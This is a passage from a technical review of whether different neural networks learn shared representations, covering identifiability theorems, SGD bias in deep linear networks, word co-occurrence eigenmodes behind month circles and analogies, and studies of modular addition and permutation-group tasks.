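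If a weighted sum of A's last-layer neurons tracks French, some weighted sum in B must track it equally well. This guarantees shared subspaces, but an SAE might still not find a French latent in both models, because Q may stretch the space and make the French direction much less prominent in B.

Real models violate the theorem's assumptions in several ways. Two models trained on finite data never produce identical probabilities. The diversity condition is plausible for GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, but it fails for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 2,048 dimensions in its last layer. Models of different widths can't be related by an invertible matrix, and language models with different tokenizers don't have the same list of outputs. The theorem therefore excludes many pairs of released models, and it covers only the last layer.

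Roeder and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to measure how close real networks' activations come to being linear transformations of each other. CCA finds the weighted sums of neurons in each network that correlate most strongly, and its score is 1 if one set of activations is an invertible linear transformation of the other. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, to match the top of an image with its bottom. Similarity rose with more training, more data, and more hidden units (from 64 to 8,192). In four sizes of GPT-2, the last layers were much more alike than three earlier layers. The GPT-2 models differ in width, so this result fits the idea behind the theorem but doesn't test the theorem itself.

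*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul et al., 2024) reaches a stronger conclusion by also making assumptions about the data. It supposes that every input x comes from a hidden vector z, which lies on a sphere and describes properties such as position and color. Each class has a center on the sphere, and the z vectors of its examples cluster around that center in a bell-shaped distribution. There must be many centers, well spread out, and different values of z must produce different inputs. Under these assumptions, if a classifier reaches the global minimum of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, its representation is a linear function of z. Two classifiers trained on different labels could therefore share a representation if both sets of labels satisfy the assumptions.

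In simulations with 100 classes, a linear map from the learned representation explained 99.8% of the variance in z when z had 5 dimensions, but only 82.1% when it had 20. With 5 dimensions and much tighter clusters, the figure fell to 65.5%. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that real properties, such as an object's pose, may not fit on a sphere this way.

In both theorems, the objective is the key variable. The theorems imply that more data, larger models or longer training will increase sharing only if we also assume that models near the optimum have representations close to the one guaranteed at the optimum.

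### Training noise in deep linear networks

Another possibility is that the optimizer itself selects among solutions with equal outputs. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, explain a result from *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) about deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear functions between them. Each network computes

M_O W_D … W₂W₁ M_I x

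where training changes only the W matrices. The matrices M_I and M_O are invertible and stay fixed. They stand for the rest of a larger network, and A and B can have different ones. The two networks can also receive the input in different forms, such as x for A and Zx for B, where Z is any invertible matrix. The correct output is a linear function of x plus random noise that is independent of x, and both networks are wide enough to compute it.

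The argument depends on stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an optimizer that estimates each step from a small random sample of the data. For a small step size η, earlier work found that SGD approximately minimizes

average loss + η × average squared gradient

where the gradient is the change in weights that a single example calls for. Among solutions with the same loss, SGD therefore prefers those with small gradients. The gradient for a layer is large if the activations coming into it are large or if the error signal coming back from later layers is large. Shrinking the activations forces the later weights to grow, which makes the error signal larger, so the two have to be traded off. Ziyin and Chuang prove that the best trade-off is unique up to a rotation. At the optimum the remaining errors are pure noise, and this removes M_I, M_O, Z and the depth from the equations, except for an overall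 scale. Every layer of A then matches every layer of B after a rotation and a rescaling.

For example, suppose a two-layer network must multiply one feature by 4 and another by 1, and the features are uncorrelated and equally variable. Network A receives the features unscaled, while network B receives the second one at ten times its normal size. In both networks, the gradients are smallest when the hidden layer represents the two features with strengths in the ratio √4 : √1, or 2 : 1. If weight decay replaces the preference for small gradients, the ratio is still 2 : 1 in A but becomes 2 : √10, or about 2 : 3.2, in B, so the hidden layer now depends on the units of the input.

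Weight decay is one of six things that Ziyin and Chuang say would break the perfect match. Infinitely small training steps would break it too, because the network would then retain traces of its starting weights, and two seeds would end in different places. So would transforming the labels, even though transforming the inputs does no harm. Ziyin and Chuang describe this asymmetry as an untested prediction. The match also fails if:

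- training stops short of the global minimum,
- the labels depend on information that only one network receives, or
- the shared solution is so sensitive to small changes in the weights that SGD cannot settle there.

This mechanism differs from the three that Huh and colleagues proposed. All the solutions compute the same function for the same task, so neither capacity nor the number of tasks can explain why SGD tends to reach one of them rather than the others. The main variable is the optimizer. Noisy SGD increases sharing, while weight decay reduces it. Width and depth make no difference once a network is wide enough.

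The exact result is unlikely to hold in practice. In the proof, every layer also matches every other layer of the same network, because the middle layers do little besides rotate their input. Layers in real networks compute different things and have nonlinear functions between them.

### Wide networks with random features

Some similarity needs no learning at all. In a random-feature network, the hidden neurons have random weights that stay fixed, and training adjusts only the output layer. If the network has N hidden neurons with weights w₁ to w_N and a nonlinear function φ, the average product of its activations on two inputs x and x′ is

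K(x, x′) = (1/N) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ·x) φ(wᵢ·x′)

This is an average of N independent terms from one distribution. By the law of large numbers, it approaches a fixed value as N grows, which is the same for every seed. Two very wide networks with different seeds therefore have almost the same geometry if they use the same φ and draw their weights from the same distribution.

This argument does predict how quickly two networks converge as they get wider. If σ is the standard deviation of one term and each network has N neurons, the difference between their values of K has a standard deviation of σ√(2/N). Making both networks four times as wide halves this standard deviation, which is about 0.14σ for 100 neurons and 0.014σ for 10,000.

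The individual neurons needn't match, though. If two networks each have 4,096 neurons with random weights and 100-dimensional inputs, a typical neuron's weight vector has a cosine similarity of only about 0.35 with its closest match in the other network. A pair-level forecast based on CKA could be nearly perfect for these networks while a forecast about single neurons failed.

The argument predicts that width increases similarity and that a different nonlinear function may change what the networks converge to. It doesn't cover the training data, because the features never depend on them. It would apply to trained networks only if training barely changed the hidden weights, but training produces most of the features that interest interpretability researchers.

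### Equal outputs from different internals

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks with identical outputs and finds that their internals are very different. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its color, so it draws one picture, such as a skull. A hidden neuron's activations across all the pixels also form a picture, so a researcher can see exactly what that neuron contributes. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, an experiment that evolved networks through a search with no fixed target. Kumar and colleagues trained the others with SGD to reproduce the same images.

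Kumar and colleagues found what they call a fractured entangled representation in the SGD networks. A representation is fractured when a network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces, each used in a different context. It is entangled when things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing the hair color in a picture also changes the foliage behind it. The evolved networks came much closer to having one separate component for each concept. The researchers hypothesize that training toward a fixed objective tends to produce fracture, and question whether larger models will avoid it.

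If they are right, two seeds might often split French in different ways, as models A and B did in the earlier example of a shared subspace. But the experiment doesn't establish this, because it compares SGD with a very different kind of search, and two SGD networks might fracture a concept in the same way. The networks are also tiny, and Kumar and colleagues say that SGD may not always have this problem. The skull example does show that networks can behave identically but have very different hidden layers. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Roeder and colleagues, which covers only the last layer of models that assign probabilities to outputs.

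Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, directly challenge the use of that theorem by asking what happens when two models' probabilities are almost, but not exactly, equal. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. They prove that for models of the form Roeder and colleagues studied, with more outputs than dimensions, the KL divergence can be arbitrarily small while the representations remain far from linearly related.

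The proof constructs such a pair. In model A, each label has a vector of length ρ, and the inputs with that label cluster near its direction. Model B uses the same vectors but assigns them to different labels, and each cluster moves with its label. Both models favor the correct label on every input, and as ρ grows, they give it nearly all the probability. Their outputs therefore become almost identical, but the clusters stay in different arrangements. In one simulation, increasing ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation stayed at or below 0.001. The small probabilities of the wrong labels contain the information about geometry, and KL divergence gives them very little weight.

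A similar rearrangement appeared in real training. Nielsen and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with a two-dimensional last layer. In one run the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the average canonical correlation was only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, so their outputs were not close even though they performed about equally well. Having only two dimensions also makes the problem worse, because with nine or more, ten clusters can all be equally far apart, and exchanging them is just a rotation or reflection.

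Nielsen and colleagues also prove a positive result, using another distance between output distributions that takes account of the small probabilities. If this distance is at most ε, their measure of how much the representations differ is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions in the last layer and the measure runs from 0 (no difference) to 1. The bound is therefore informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.0005 for a last layer with 1,000 dimensions. The CIFAR-10 models were too far apart to meet this condition. In small synthetic tasks, wider networks were closer to each other on the new distance and had more similar representations, which agrees with the capacity hypothesis.

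These results undermine the assumption that models near the optimum must have nearly the same representation, so a forecast based only on two models' losses could be badly wrong. Comparing the models' full output probabilities might work better, but the theory covers only the last layer.

### What each theory predicts

Most of these theories predict whether a factor makes convergence more or less likely, but not by how much. The random-feature argument gives a rate, but only for features that are never trained, and the deep linear result gives an exact value, but only under conditions that real training violates. None of them predicts how much less likely a French feature is to recur if model B sees a tenth as much French, or which features of a real model will recur.

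The theories also disagree in ways that experiments could test. Weight decay should increase sharing if it works by favoring simple solutions, as Huh and colleagues suggest, but should reduce sharing if the deep linear result carries over to real networks. The capacity hypothesis predicts that sharing will keep increasing with width, but in deep linear networks width should stop mattering beyond a minimum. The table gives the predicted effect of each variable on how much two models share.

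| Variable | Platonic mechanisms | Identifiability theorems | Deep linear networks | Random features | Fractured representations | Nearly equal outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Larger models share more | Silent, unless size brings models closer to the optimum | No effect above a minimum width | Wider networks share more; differences shrink as 1/√N | Larger size may not help | Proof is silent; wider networks shared more in small tests |
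| Data overlap | More shared information allows more sharing | Needs the same output probabilities, or data from the same hidden variables | Invertible changes to inputs have no effect; unshared information reduces sharing | Silent | Silent on overlap; fracture likelier where data are sparse | Silent |
| Objective | More tasks, more sharing | Linear match at the optimum for certain objectives; silent on others | Transforming the labels reduces sharing | Silent | A single fixed target encourages fracture | Low cross-entropy does not guarantee sharing |
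| Architecture | Matters less as models grow | No effect if both reach the optimum and have last layers of equal width | No effect above a minimum width | A different nonlinear function can change the shared geometry | Silent | Silent |
| Optimizer | Better optimization and stronger regularization increase sharing | Silent, if it reaches the optimum | SGD noise increases sharing; weight decay reduces it | Silent | SGD and open-ended search give different internals | Silent |
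| Training length | Silent, unless it improves the solution | Silent, unless it brings models closer to the optimum | More sharing as SGD nears its preferred solution, if it can settle there | Silent | Silent | Silent; lower loss alone need not increase sharing |

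## Deriving shared features from word statistics

For a few groups of words, such as the months of the year, researchers can predict the features by counting words in text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest derivation. It derives the coordinates of each month in a model's activation space from how often pairs of words appear near each other.

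### From word counts to word embeddings

The derivation is about word embedding models, such as word2vec, which give every word one fixed vector regardless of context. These models learn from co-occurrence, meaning how often two words appear close together. Let Pᵢ be the probability that a randomly chosen word is word i, and Pᵢⱼ the probability that a randomly chosen pair of nearby words is i and j. Karkada and colleagues count pairs up to 16 words apart and give closer pairs more weight. If two words have nothing to do with each other, Pᵢⱼ equals PᵢPⱼ. The normalized co-occurrence measures the departure from this:

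Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

The co-occurrence score is 0 for words that appear together as often as expected by chance, −2 for words that never appear together, and close to 2 for words that appear together far more often than chance. Two words that appear together at twice the chance rate score 0.67.

Training adjusts the word vectors until the inner product of each pair is close to Mᵢⱼ. A model with fewer dimensions than words can't match every entry, so it keeps the strongest patterns in M. These patterns are eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector v is a list with one number per word that multiplication by M only rescales, so that Mv = λv. One eigenvector might have positive numbers for animals and negative ones for plants. The eigenvalue λ measures the strength of the pattern, and an eigenvector together with its eigenvalue is called an eigenmode. A model with d dimensions learns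 the d strongest eigenmodes, and the coordinate of word i along each one is √λ × v(i).

In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) showed that, in a close approximation to word2vec, the final embeddings depend on the corpus and the training settings, and the seed can change them only by a rotation.

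### Why the months form a circle

The main assumption is that how often two months co-occur depends only on the interval between them. January and February should then have the same score as June and July, and each row of the 12 × 12 table for the months is the row above shifted by one place.

We can give each month a position x on a scale from −1 to 1 that wraps around, so that neighboring months are 1/6 apart. Let C(a) be the score of two months separated by a. To see whether the pattern cos(kx) is an eigenvector, we multiply it by the table:

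Σₐ C(a) cos(k(x + a)) = [Σₐ C(a) cos(ka)] × cos(kx)

The sum runs over all twelve intervals. Expanding the cosine on the left also produces a term with sin(ka), but this cancels because C is the same for a and −a. The result is the original pattern times a number, so cos(kx) is an eigenvector and the number in brackets is its eigenvalue. The same steps work for sin(kx) and give the same eigenvalue. Each pattern must complete a whole number of cycles in a year, so k can only be kₙ = πn. Apart from a constant, the coordinates of a month are therefore

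a₁cos(πx), a₁sin(πx), a₂cos(2πx), a₂sin(2πx), …

The first two coordinates place the months on a circle, 30 degrees apart. The next two place them on a smaller circle, 60 degrees apart, so January and July land on the same point.

The amplitudes aₙ depend on how quickly co-occurrence falls with distance. In Wikipedia the fall is roughly exponential, at a rate set by a constant σ. "January" near "April" could mean the January before or the one after, so the formula adds up the contributions from both directions around the year. For a large number of evenly spaced words, the amplitudes are

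aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²))

With σ = 1, chosen here for illustration, a₁ = √(2/(1 + π²)) ≈ 0.43 and a₂ = √(2/(1 + 4π²)) ≈ 0.22. The paper's exact formula for a finite number of words gives 0.43 and 0.23 for twelve months. The first circle accounts for about 61% of the variance among the month vectors and the second for about 17%, so a two-dimensional plot of the months shows a circle. A third dimension adds a wave that rises and falls twice around the circle, bending it into a saddle.

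### How the predictions compare with models

Karkada and colleagues estimated σ from English Wikipedia and compared the predicted arrangement with word embeddings from the same text and with activations in Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. In both, the months formed a circle in calendar order. The theory correctly predicted the frequencies and relative amplitudes, but usually not the overall scale. One reason is that the derivation assumes M has no negative eigenvalues, but about half the eigenvalues in the Wikipedia table are negative.

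The comparison with word embeddings is a limited test because Karkada and colleagues obtained those embeddings by computing the eigenvectors of M, without running word2vec. The agreement shows that month co-occurrence in Wikipedia depends mainly on the interval between months, but it provides little evidence about training. Gemma provides a more independent test because Google trained it to predict the next token on a much broader body of text, but it is only one language model, and the comparison was mostly visual. Earlier researchers also saw circles of months in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama-3 8B, which suggests that the result is not peculiar to Gemma.

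*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) measures the match using text8, a 17-million-word extract from Wikipedia. Averaging over all pairs of months with the same interval explained 87% of the variation in the month table. The predicted and actual positions had an average cosine of 0.96 over the first four dimensions, compared with 0.35 when the month labels were shuffled. Consecutive months were typically 31 degrees apart on the first circle and 66 on the second, close to the predicted 30 and 60. But text8 and the larger corpus both come from Wikipedia, so this is not strong evidence that the statistic holds in other kinds of text.

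Karkada and colleagues also applied the theory to years and places. The years from 1700 to 2020 don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve instead of a circle. The 48 contiguous US states are unevenly spaced, which rules out an exact formula, but a computer can find the eigenvectors of a table that depends only on distance. Both observed arrangements resembled the predictions, with some exceptions. In the word embeddings, the curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, because so many Wikipedia articles discuss them. Gemma's tokenizer splits years into digits, and the model represents 1735, 1835 and 1935 as unusually similar. The strongest pattern in Gemma's representations of the states separated two-token names, such as New York, from the rest, and Karkada and colleagues excluded it from the comparison. A second model with a different tokenizer might share the map of the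 states but not this pattern.

### Why the circle survives without month pairs

The circle also appears when the embeddings have no direct information about pairs of months. Karkada and colleagues replaced every month–month entry in the Wikipedia table with zero, as if any two months co-occurred only by chance. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months appear together, but deleting those sentences would also have removed some of the months' co-occurrences with other words. In 1,000-dimensional embeddings of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products between their vectors were close to the original entries.

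Their explanation is that the time of year affects many words besides the months. "Ski" is more common in text about winter, so it co-occurs with "December" more than with "August". To model this, they introduce a hidden variable t for the time of year and suppose that word i is most common around its own season tᵢ:

P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is largest at zero and averages to zero over the year. If words are otherwise independent, then averaging over the year gives

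Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ × (1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

where K depends only on the gap between the two seasons. The symmetry that the first derivation assumed for the months is now a consequence of the hidden variable, and it holds for every seasonal word. If there are N such words, the leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to N. Erasing the month pairs changes 144 entries however large N is, and this can shift an eigenvalue by at most 12 times the largest change to any entry. With enough seasonal words the effect is negligible.

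Karkada and colleagues tested this by building embeddings from a table of just the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again with the month pairs erased. The months came out in the right order, but not when the number words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words. The effect also requires a limited number of dimensions, because a model with one dimension per word could reproduce the zeros.

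### Analogies, hierarchies and the night sky

The approach also works for features with two values. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, use it to explain why the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". They describe each word by a list of attributes, such as male or female and royal or not, and code each one as αᵢₖ = +1 or −1. They assume that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. In the simplest case, where both values of each attribute are equally common,

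log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ) = constant + Σₖ γₖ αᵢₖ αⱼₖ

The left side nearly equals Mᵢⱼ when co-occurrence is not too far from chance. Each attribute produces one eigenmode. The eigenmode's pattern is the list of which words have the attribute, and γₖ sets its strength. A word's vector is then its list of attributes, each multiplied by a fixed amount. Subtracting "man" from "king" leaves only the difference in royalty, and adding this to "woman" gives "queen".

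In the model, an analogy also needs enough dimensions to store the attributes it relies on. An embedding with few dimensions stores only strong attributes, and each further dimension adds a weaker one. When Korchinski and colleagues added random noise to the table, accuracy stayed high as dimensions were added, but fell once the embedding had enough of them to start storing the noise. The analogies, like the circle of months, remained even without the pairs that seem to define them. On Wikipedia, erasing the co-occurrence of every pair in a family of analogies, such as countries and their capitals, barely reduced accuracy.

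Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extend the theory to categories within categories. They assume that words co-occur less the further apart they are in WordNet, a database that records, for example, that an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. Under this assumption, they prove that stronger eigenmodes make broader distinctions. In their example, one mode separates plants from animals, and two weaker modes of equal strength separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. Across many sampled families of words, the predicted patterns matched both word embeddings and the output vectors of Gemma 2B clearly better than shuffled labels did.

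Storan and colleagues generalize the derivation to any symmetry. For stars and constellations, the theory predicts that if co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, a model will place them on a sphere and add finer patterns in a definite order. They found this order in five of seven language models. Co-occurrence also followed angle in four star-observing guides totaling 131,000 words, but the researchers had chosen those guides from 24 astronomy books because they showed this relationship. In text8, which is 130 times as long, the correlation between co-occurrence and position was 0.01, because most uses of the relevant words had nothing to do with the sky. A model trained only on text8 would presumably learn the circle of months but not the sphere.

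### What this implies for universality

These papers explain the geometry of particular models. They do not rank features by eigenvalue and check whether the ranking predicts which features recur in a second model. The theory's implications for universality are therefore inferred, and the inference is strongest for word embeddings.

Strong eigenmodes should recur in any two models whose corpora share the underlying statistic. Suppose the table for corpus A has eigenvalues of 10, 6.0 and 5.9, with the rest below 1, and the differences in corpus B's table can shift each eigenvalue by at most 0.5. Standard results on perturbed matrices then guarantee that the strongest eigenmode differs in direction by no more than about 8 degrees between A and B. An eigenmode with an eigenvalue of 0.3 might have no counterpart in B.

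A candidate predictor should use both the size of an eigenvalue and its distance from its neighbors, as the second and third modes show. They span a plane that is as stable as the first pattern, but their eigenvalues are so close that the two patterns can mix freely within it. If the eigenvalues are exactly equal, as for the sine and cosine of the months, the theory determines the plane but not the axes. One model might have an axis from January to July, and another might have one from March to September. Nava and Wyart compare whole subspaces for this reason.

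The theory also suggests how a model's size and training length affect which modes it learns. If one model has 1,000 dimensions and another has 500, the smaller one should have only the 500 strongest modes. Karkada and colleagues (2025) found that word2vec-like models learn their modes one at a time until they run out of dimensions. The strong modes presumably come first, so if training stops early, the model would lack the weak ones.

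For the example of the French latent, the theory surprisingly predicts that a tenfold cut in French text would not weaken the association between French words. Suppose a fraction f of the text is French, and French words appear independently of each other within that fraction. Two French words then co-occur at 1/f times the chance rate, which gives M = 2(1 − f)/(1 + f). This is 1.64 when French makes up 10% of the text and 1.96 when it makes up 1%. Eigenvalues grow with the number of words that share a pattern, so the French mode would weaken mainly if many French words became too rare to enter the vocabulary. Less French would also make the counts noisier. The prediction may not carry over to language models, because their training loss is averaged over tokens, which gives rare text less influence.

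### Limits of the derivation

The theory uses only pairs of words, so it can't describe features that depend on longer context. For example, "May" is also a verb, so Karkada and colleagues excluded it when they fitted the axes for the word embeddings. In Gemma, "May" was also off the circle when the prompt was only the name of the month, but the distortion faded in the later layers when the prompt began "The month of the year is".

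*World Properties without World Models* (2026) gives some idea of how much pairwise statistics leave out. Fixed word vectors predicted the locations of places and the years in which historical figures died, and they reproduced much of what earlier researchers had found in language models. The language models did better on several tasks, mostly by choosing the right country or century more often, and much of their remaining advantage came from identifying which person or place a name referred to. Fixed vectors for individual Wikipedia entries matched Pythia-2.8B on locations and Llama-2-7B on years of death.

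It is less clear why a language model should learn the eigenmodes of M. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that the average effect of attention, the operation that moves information between words, correlates strongly with co-occurrence. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) argues that training a model to predict the next token factorizes a different table, which relates words to the contexts that precede them. If so, a mode's strength in M may be only a rough guide to its strength in a language model. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) examines when meaningful geometry can arise without co-occurrence statistics, so a weak mode in M may not rule a feature out.

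The word families studied so far (months, years, places and taxonomies) also have an obvious notion of distance. Storan and colleagues say that many other families will have no such symmetry. For those families, a researcher can still compute the eigenmodes of M numerically, but has no formula for them and no guarantee that people can interpret them.

Finally, eigenmodes differ from SAE latents. The first mode of the months assigns a positive or negative number to nearly every month, whereas an SAE's sparse code might describe the same plane with a separate latent for each season. The theory predicts the plane but not how an SAE will divide it, so predicting the latents would require another rule.

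## Small tasks whose solutions are known

Researchers use small algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic with remainders, to study how training settles on one of several equally good solutions. They can list the possible solutions mathematically, then train many networks and count how many learn each one. This doesn't require an SAE, so unstable latents don't affect the count.

### Adding by rotation

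Modular addition is addition that wraps around. With a modulus of 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6, and 5 + 4 = 2 because 9 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2. The network receives two numbers a and b and scores every possible answer c.

One solution places the seven numbers evenly around a circle, about 51.4 degrees apart. The number 5 is then at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. These angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 102.9, the position of 2. The network can score each candidate by its closeness to this angle:

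score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Here p is the modulus and k is the frequency, which is 1 in this example. If k = 2, each step is twice as long and the numbers go around the circle twice, but the method still works. Frequencies k and p − k give mirror images of the same circle, so an odd modulus has (p − 1)/2 different frequencies, which is 3 for p = 7 and 29 for p = 59.

A single frequency ranks the correct answer first, but only narrowly. Adding the scores from several frequencies widens the gap, because an answer that is close at one frequency is far off at another. With a modulus of 7, the totals are:

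| Frequencies used | Correct answer | Off by 1 | Off by 2 | Off by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| 1 and 2 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With a modulus of 59 and one frequency, the best wrong answer scores 0.994, so it is not surprising that networks use several.

When the modulus is prime, no frequency is better than any other. Suppose the modulus is 7 and we multiply every number by 2. Then 5 + 4 = 2 becomes 3 + 1 = 4, which is also true, and the circle that had frequency 2 for the old numbers has frequency 1 for the new ones. We can relabel the numbers this way to turn any frequency into frequency 1 without changing the task, so only chance, such as the starting weights or the choice of training examples, can favor one of them.

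### The Clock and the Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two algorithms that a network can use to combine the two angles. One of them, the Clock, adds the angles directly. A team led by Neel Nanda had earlier found it in a small transformer. Adding the angles requires multiplying their sines and cosines, since cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and attention can multiply.

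The Pizza uses the midpoint between the two points on the circle. The midpoint of 5 and 4 lies in the direction of 231.4 degrees, and doubling this angle gives the sum of the two points' angles. Because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, the doubling needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs. When two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is near the center and its direction is hard to read. The Pizza's score is the Clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the center, |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|. At frequency 1, this distance is 0.90 for 5 and 4 but only 0.22 for 5 and 1. At frequency 2, it is 0.62 for the first pair and 0.90 for the second, so a second circle can handle pairs that the first handles poorly.

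Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59. In a network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the output scores and the Clock formula 75%. They also rated each network from 0 to 1, with a higher rating meaning that the correct answer's score depends less on a − b. This network rated 0.17, and one with ordinary attention rated 0.85, as we would expect if it used the Clock.

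Zhong and colleagues then blended the two designs using an attention rate. A rate of 1 keeps ordinary attention, 0 replaces it with the constant, and values in between mix them. Networks with low rates mostly learned the Pizza and those with high rates mostly learned the Clock. Wider networks needed a higher rate to learn the Clock, and the boundary between the algorithms was almost a straight line across widths from 32 to 512. They suggest that extra width strengthens the linear layers more than it strengthens attention.

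Zhong and colleagues describe the transition between Clocks and Pizzas as sharp but also continuous, and suggest that some networks near the boundary are hybrids, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas. They drew the boundary by fitting a logistic regression to the runs, so it works as a simple prediction rule, though it describes the same runs it was fitted to. The rule also leaves out most networks. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached full accuracy had circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study.

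### Reordering five objects

Modular addition is one of a family of tasks in which a network receives two operations from a group, a and b, and must name the combined operation ab. A group is a set of reversible operations in which doing one after another always gives an operation in the set. Rotations by multiples of one-seventh of a full turn form a group that works like addition with a modulus of 7. The 120 ways of reordering five objects form another group, called S₅.

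Chughtai and colleagues proposed a single algorithm for all finite groups. The network stores a matrix for each operation, chosen so that multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for ab. It multiplies this product by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate c and adds up the diagonal entries. The total is largest when c = ab. Such a set of matrices is called a representation, and it is irreducible if it can't be split into smaller ones. For modular addition, each frequency is an irreducible representation. S₅ has six useful irreducible representations. The smallest, called the sign, assigns +1 to reorderings made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The others use matrices with four, five or six rows.

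Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds each, and concluded that every network used this algorithm. The representations varied, however. Over 50 seeds on S₅, networks most often learned the sign representation and the standard representation, which is one of the two with four rows. They learned the other four-row representation and the two five-row ones less often, and never learned the six-row one. Most networks used two representations, but some used more. Transformers consistently learned fewer than simpler networks, despite having more parameters.

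Counts like these can be used to forecast which features a network will learn. For instance, the six-row representation never appeared in 50 runs, so it probably appears in fewer than about 6% of runs of this recipe. Unlike the frequencies in modular addition, these representations differ in size and usefulness, and networks learn some more often than others. But Chughtai and colleagues could not find a rule that predicted the counts. Smaller representations were generally more common, but networks learned the standard representation more often than the other four-row one, even though the other would have performed better for the same total size of weights.

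### A dispute about the same networks

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup for S₅ and a larger group and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the trivial case of the sign. In their account, the neurons respond to cosets, which are blocks of related operations, such as the 24 reorderings that send object 1 to position 5. A neuron gives the same value to every operation in a block, and pairs of neurons test whether ab falls in a particular block. Enough of these tests identify ab uniquely.

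Across 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 on the larger group, more than 99.2% of neurons fitted this description to some degree, most of them almost perfectly. The best evidence came from replacing ReLU with the absolute value. In the coset account, a neuron detects whether two signals cancel to zero, and ReLU does this badly because it discards negative values, so the replacement should help. Accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell, even though the networks had not been trained with the absolute value. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this. Much of the earlier evidence fits both accounts, because a neuron that is constant on cosets also appears concentrated on particular representations.

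The dispute affects which features count as shared. Stander and colleagues found that circuits for one subgroup appeared as one representation in some runs and a different one in others, even though they behaved identically. A researcher who lists representations would report two features, while one who lists cosets would report a match.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argues that both accounts describe individual neurons correctly but do not explain precisely how the neurons combine to produce the answer. The paper's own explanation did not hold for some of the 100 networks used to test it. So even when researchers completely understand a task, they can disagree about how networks solve it.

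### One algorithm or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock, the Pizza and the coset circuits are versions of a single method. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In their account, each frequency similarly narrows the answer to an approximate coset, a set of numbers close together on that frequency's circle, and several frequencies together leave only one answer.

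This description makes a quantitative prediction, though it is so general that it risks fitting any network that uses waves. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, five random frequencies are enough for a modulus of 59, and seven for a modulus of 590, to give a 90% chance that the correct answer beats every other by at least a tenth of its score. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, both in the two kinds of transformer and in simpler networks.

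*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a second paper by several of the same researchers, examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In each network, the researchers looked at the inputs to the hidden neurons for one frequency. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance in both networks, and the points filled the same disc that midpoints would fill. The paper concludes that the Clock does not occur naturally. However, a network that receives the two numbers side by side, without adding their embeddings, used four dimensions and formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Architecture therefore still made a difference, but what mattered was whether the embeddings were added, not whether the network used attention.

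The two networks that Zhong and colleagues compared did differ in how the output depends on a − b and in how it responds to small changes in each input. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the same networks were alike at an earlier stage of the computation. Both results can be true, and whether the networks "learned the same thing" depends on which stage we compare.

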